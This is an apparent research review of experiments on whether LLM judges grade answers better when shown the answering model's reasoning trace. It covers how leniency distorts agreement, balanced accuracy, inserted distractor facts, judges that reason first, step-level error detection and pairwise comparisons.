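| Judge | What it reads | Agreement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 58.2% | 84% | 50% |
| | Answer and trace | 33.2% | 96% | 86% |
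| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answer only | 63.4% | 91% | 45% |
| | Answer and trace | 76.2% | 75% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Answer only | 74.0% | 89% | 30% |
| | Answer and trace | 74.0% | 83% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer only | 75.8% | 91% | 29% |
| | Answer and trace | 84.0% | 56% | 8% |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak, including Qwen3-8B, agreed with the truth less often when they saw the trace. Two of the three strong judges agreed with it more often, and GPT-4o's agreement didn't change. The researchers conclude that traces mislead weak judges, while strong ones can partly use them as evidence.

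A trace can contain such evidence even when the answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B answered 1958 when asked what year Toyota first came to the United States. In its trace, the model mentioned that some sources give 1957, the correct year, but dismissed them. A judge that knows a little about the subject could use that hint.

### Why agreement can mislead

The strong judges' accuracy is less impressive when compared with a baseline that rejects every answer. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, this baseline would be correct 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.1 was with the trace. Claude did better than the baseline, but it also became much stricter, accepting only 56% of the right answers, down from 91%.

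On GSM8K, by contrast, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so a judge that accepts everything scores 94%. Judging its own answers, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% without the trace and 94.6% with it. With the trace, it accepted 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without it. It became more lenient on both datasets, which lowered its score where most answers were wrong and raised it where most were right.

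Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that doesn't depend on how many answers are right:

balanced accuracy = (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

A judge that accepts or rejects every answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 57% when it saw the trace. On Natural Questions, it fell from 67% to 55%, Claude's fell from 81% to 74%, and GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 77%. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved, from 73% to 76%, but the set had just 116 right answers, so a change that small could be chance.

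Of the answers Claude accepted, 49% were right when it saw only the answer and 69% when it also saw the trace. A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might still prefer the stricter verdicts Claude gave with the trace. But those verdicts don't show that Claude became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Leniency also hides differences between models. Collot and colleagues show that if a judge estimates how often two models are right, then

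measured difference = (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) × true difference

Suppose one model is right 20 percentage points more often than another, and Qwen3-8B judges both as it did on Natural Questions. It would measure a difference of about 7 points if it saw only the answers and 2 points if it also saw the reasoning traces.

The fairest test in the study used 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500. Agreement fell for five of the six judges when they saw the traces. The largest drop was for Qwen3-14B, from 80.0% to 56.4%. GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude each fell by about 2 points. Only Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weak judges, improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%. With 140 answers, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that strong judges benefit from traces.

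### Traces from a stronger model

The gains for strong judges on Natural Questions also mostly disappeared when larger Qwen models wrote the answers. With traces from Qwen3-14B, Claude's agreement didn't change and the other two strong judges did slightly worse. With traces from Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 3.4 points, but Claude and GPT-4o each lost 2.6.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning traces misled every judge that read them. The model answered 46.4% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer or rejected every answer would have been right only about half the time.

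| Judge | Agreement: answer only | Agreement: with trace | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 50.6% | 23% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.4% | 49.0% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 51.6% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 55.8% | 12% | 63% |

Claude and GPT-4o each lost more than 34 points. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces are so plausible and well organised that even strong judges accept them.

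The comparison between answering models is less reliable. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of Natural Questions correctly in the main test but 44.8% in a later one, so the researchers must have used different selections of questions. Some selections may have suited the judges better than others. This doesn't affect the comparison within each row of the table, because the judge sees the same answers with and without their traces.

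A model might also accept an answer because it wrote the trace itself. To test this, the researchers had Qwen3-8B judge each answer immediately after giving it. It accepted 61.4% of its answers, compared with 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge and read the same kind of trace. The trace seems to persuade the model regardless of who wrote it.

### Irrelevant facts in the trace

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four general facts that were true but irrelevant to the questions into the traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When the facts appeared at the start of the trace, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Facts at the end usually had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's rate, for example, fell only to 39.2%.

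The researchers then made one of the four statements false, for example by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. When the statements came at the start of the trace, this change lowered acceptance by another 5 points for GPT-4o and 2 points for Qwen3-8B, and had no effect for DeepSeek-V3.1. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both the fluency of a trace and its factual accuracy. But a judge can notice that a trace looks odd without checking its reasoning. The inserted statements were irrelevant to the answers, and 44.8% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted only 1% of answers must have rejected nearly all the right ones. True statements caused most of the drop in acceptance, which suggests that the judges reacted mainly to the interruption.

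### Judges that reason before they answer

None of these judges could check the traces in writing, because the prompt told them to reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Tu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as a rejection, although a judge might also give that reply to an answer it would rate as probably correct. When Claude saw only the answer, it did not reply "certain" for about a third of the correct answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems, so its strictness may partly reflect uncertainty about problems it had no room to work through.

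Judges are usually more accurate when they write out their reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues tested this with three small Qwen3 models that compared pairs of responses from RewardBench. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest, Qwen3-4B, from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat questions. On ordinary chat questions, it was already right 95% of the time and gained only 1 point. Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging without it. Giving the model seven worked examples instead took about eight times as much computation and improved accuracy less than half as much on average.

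Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse response in each pair, then measured how often Qwen3-4B's verdict stayed the same. It stayed the same in 74% of cases without written reasoning and 83% with it. Reasoning therefore gave the judge some protection against being persuaded by extra text, though far from complete. Reasoning also needs a capable judge, since the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, stayed below 50% on difficult chat questions with or without it.

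How much a judge benefits from reasoning depends on how much the task requires working out. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on three sets of response pairs and found the largest gains in mathematics and coding. On knowledge and safety questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning led it to consider things irrelevant to the question. For safety questions, Jayarao and colleagues found that a detailed rubric helped Qwen3-4B more than reasoning did. The rubric raised its accuracy from 84% to 95%, compared with 88% for reasoning.

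These results suggest that Tu and colleagues would have found less harm on mathematics if their judges had reasoned first. The factual results might have changed less, because a judge can't work out the name of someone in a music video by reasoning. But neither study of the judge's own reasoning tested whether that reasoning helps a judge resist a misleading trace.

### Judges that reason about someone else's reasoning

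*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question. Its judges read a solution with its working, reasoned about it and then gave a yes/no verdict. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems that every answering model got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to the stronger model's errors coming from harder problems. The same pattern appeared when reasoning models were the judges.

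Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. Judges often solve the problem themselves first and compare the results, which fails if their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, the judge's own solution was wrong in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct one.

A judge is especially easy to mislead when it makes the same mistake as the answering model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own. As in the studies of written reasoning, checking was more useful for mathematics and logic than for recalling facts.

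Judges can also write reasoning without checking much. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined what OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about reasoning steps that the researchers had altered. When o4-mini caught an alteration, it used phrases such as "does not follow", and when it missed one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". Any judge that accepts a step would probably use such words, so they don't prove that o4-mini skipped the check. The kinds of steps it missed are more informative, since it caught more errors in steps with fractions, roots and sums, and missed more in steps with procedural words such as "let" and "substitute".

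The newest judges in these studies are better at finding errors, but still miss many. Wang and colleagues tested them on 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that the judge flags (*e*) and the share of right steps that it leaves alone (*c*):

balanced F1 = 2ec / (e + c)

With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Of the steps Claude flagged, 82% were wrong, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. Several judges working together can catch more of them. A panel of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B outscored both Claude and Gemini, although each copy alone scored lower than either.

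So strong judges can check a large part of a mathematical trace. Tu and colleagues couldn't show this because their judges gave instant verdicts. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the same judges on the final answers alone, so a judge that finds 62.5% of the wrong steps might still do better by ignoring the trace and solving the problem itself.

### Which steps mattered

A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because a model may correct it later or never rely on it. To use a trace well, a judge would also need some idea of which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can identify those steps.

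They measured a step's importance by rerunning the model. Suppose the model reaches its original answer in 52% of runs that continue from just before a step, and in 94% of runs that continue from just after it. The step's advantage is the difference:

advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

Here it is 0.42. Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 runs at each point, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. The example comes from a real trace in which the model writes that the coordinates of a point may be wrong, and then finds an error in them. Earlier in the same trace, it writes almost the same words about how it set up the problem, but that step had no effect.

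Four Qwen models served as judges, reading each trace and estimating the advantage of every step. Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential. The larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

Training helped, mainly on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, close to the maximum the noise allowed. Only 8% to 16% were consequential when the answer was right. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be easier because the decisive step is often the one that states the final answer.

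A judge can find a false step without knowing how much it mattered to the answer. A logically necessary step can also have no advantage, if the model would always have written something equivalent. The traces came from small models, mostly without their long reasoning mode. Still, the result may help explain why some judges become too strict when they see a trace. Judges that can't tell which steps the answer depends on may reject a right answer over a mistake that made no difference.

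### Traces in pairs

Tu and colleagues tested only single answers, and seeing a second trace could help or hurt the judge. If both traces are equally fluent, the judge can't use fluency to choose between them and can focus on the point where they diverge. But if the wrong answer has the more polished trace, comparison could make the problem worse, as it did with confident answers in the distractor tests.

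Lin, Zhang and Feng (*To Reason or to Fabricate*, 2026) provide some indirect evidence from training. They wanted to stop a model from remembering an answer and then inventing reasoning to justify it. In their method, a judge compares each ordinary trace with one the same model wrote after seeing the correct answer, and the ordinary trace earns a reward if the judge prefers it. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with different rewards.

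| Reward for reasoning, in addition to correctness | Trained on mathematics | Trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Score for each trace alone | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Comparisons among ordinary traces | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Comparisons with traces written after seeing the answer | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Comparing traces did better than scoring them one at a time, but both did worse than ignoring the reasoning and rewarding only correct answers. Comparison helped only when one trace was a deliberate example of the fault the judge had to find. The pointwise baseline used a standard reward model, so the second and third rows may differ in more than format.

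In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare pairs of chatbot responses, once with the thinking traces and once without. They were studying how much of a conversation's history a model needs, and had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so their experiment can't show whether the traces made the judge more accurate. They also had no traces for GPT-5.2, because that model's traces are hidden. Only the developer can show a judge the traces of such models.

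A better test would give current judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers and let them reason before deciding. Each judge would evaluate answers one at a time and in pairs, with each answer shown in three forms: the final answer alone, the raw response, and the response with its trace. For single answers, the researchers should report how many right answers and how many wrong answers each judge accepts. Collot and colleagues point out that pairs with one right and one wrong answer are already balanced.

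The answers should come from both weak and strong models, and include right answers with flawed reasoning. Tu and colleagues call these the most critical case, because a judge that rejects them has assessed the reasoning instead of the answer. It would also help to replace some reasoning traces with different ones that reach the same answer. This wouldn't change whether the answer was right, so if it often changed the verdict, the judge would be responding to how the answer was argued for rather than to whether it was right.
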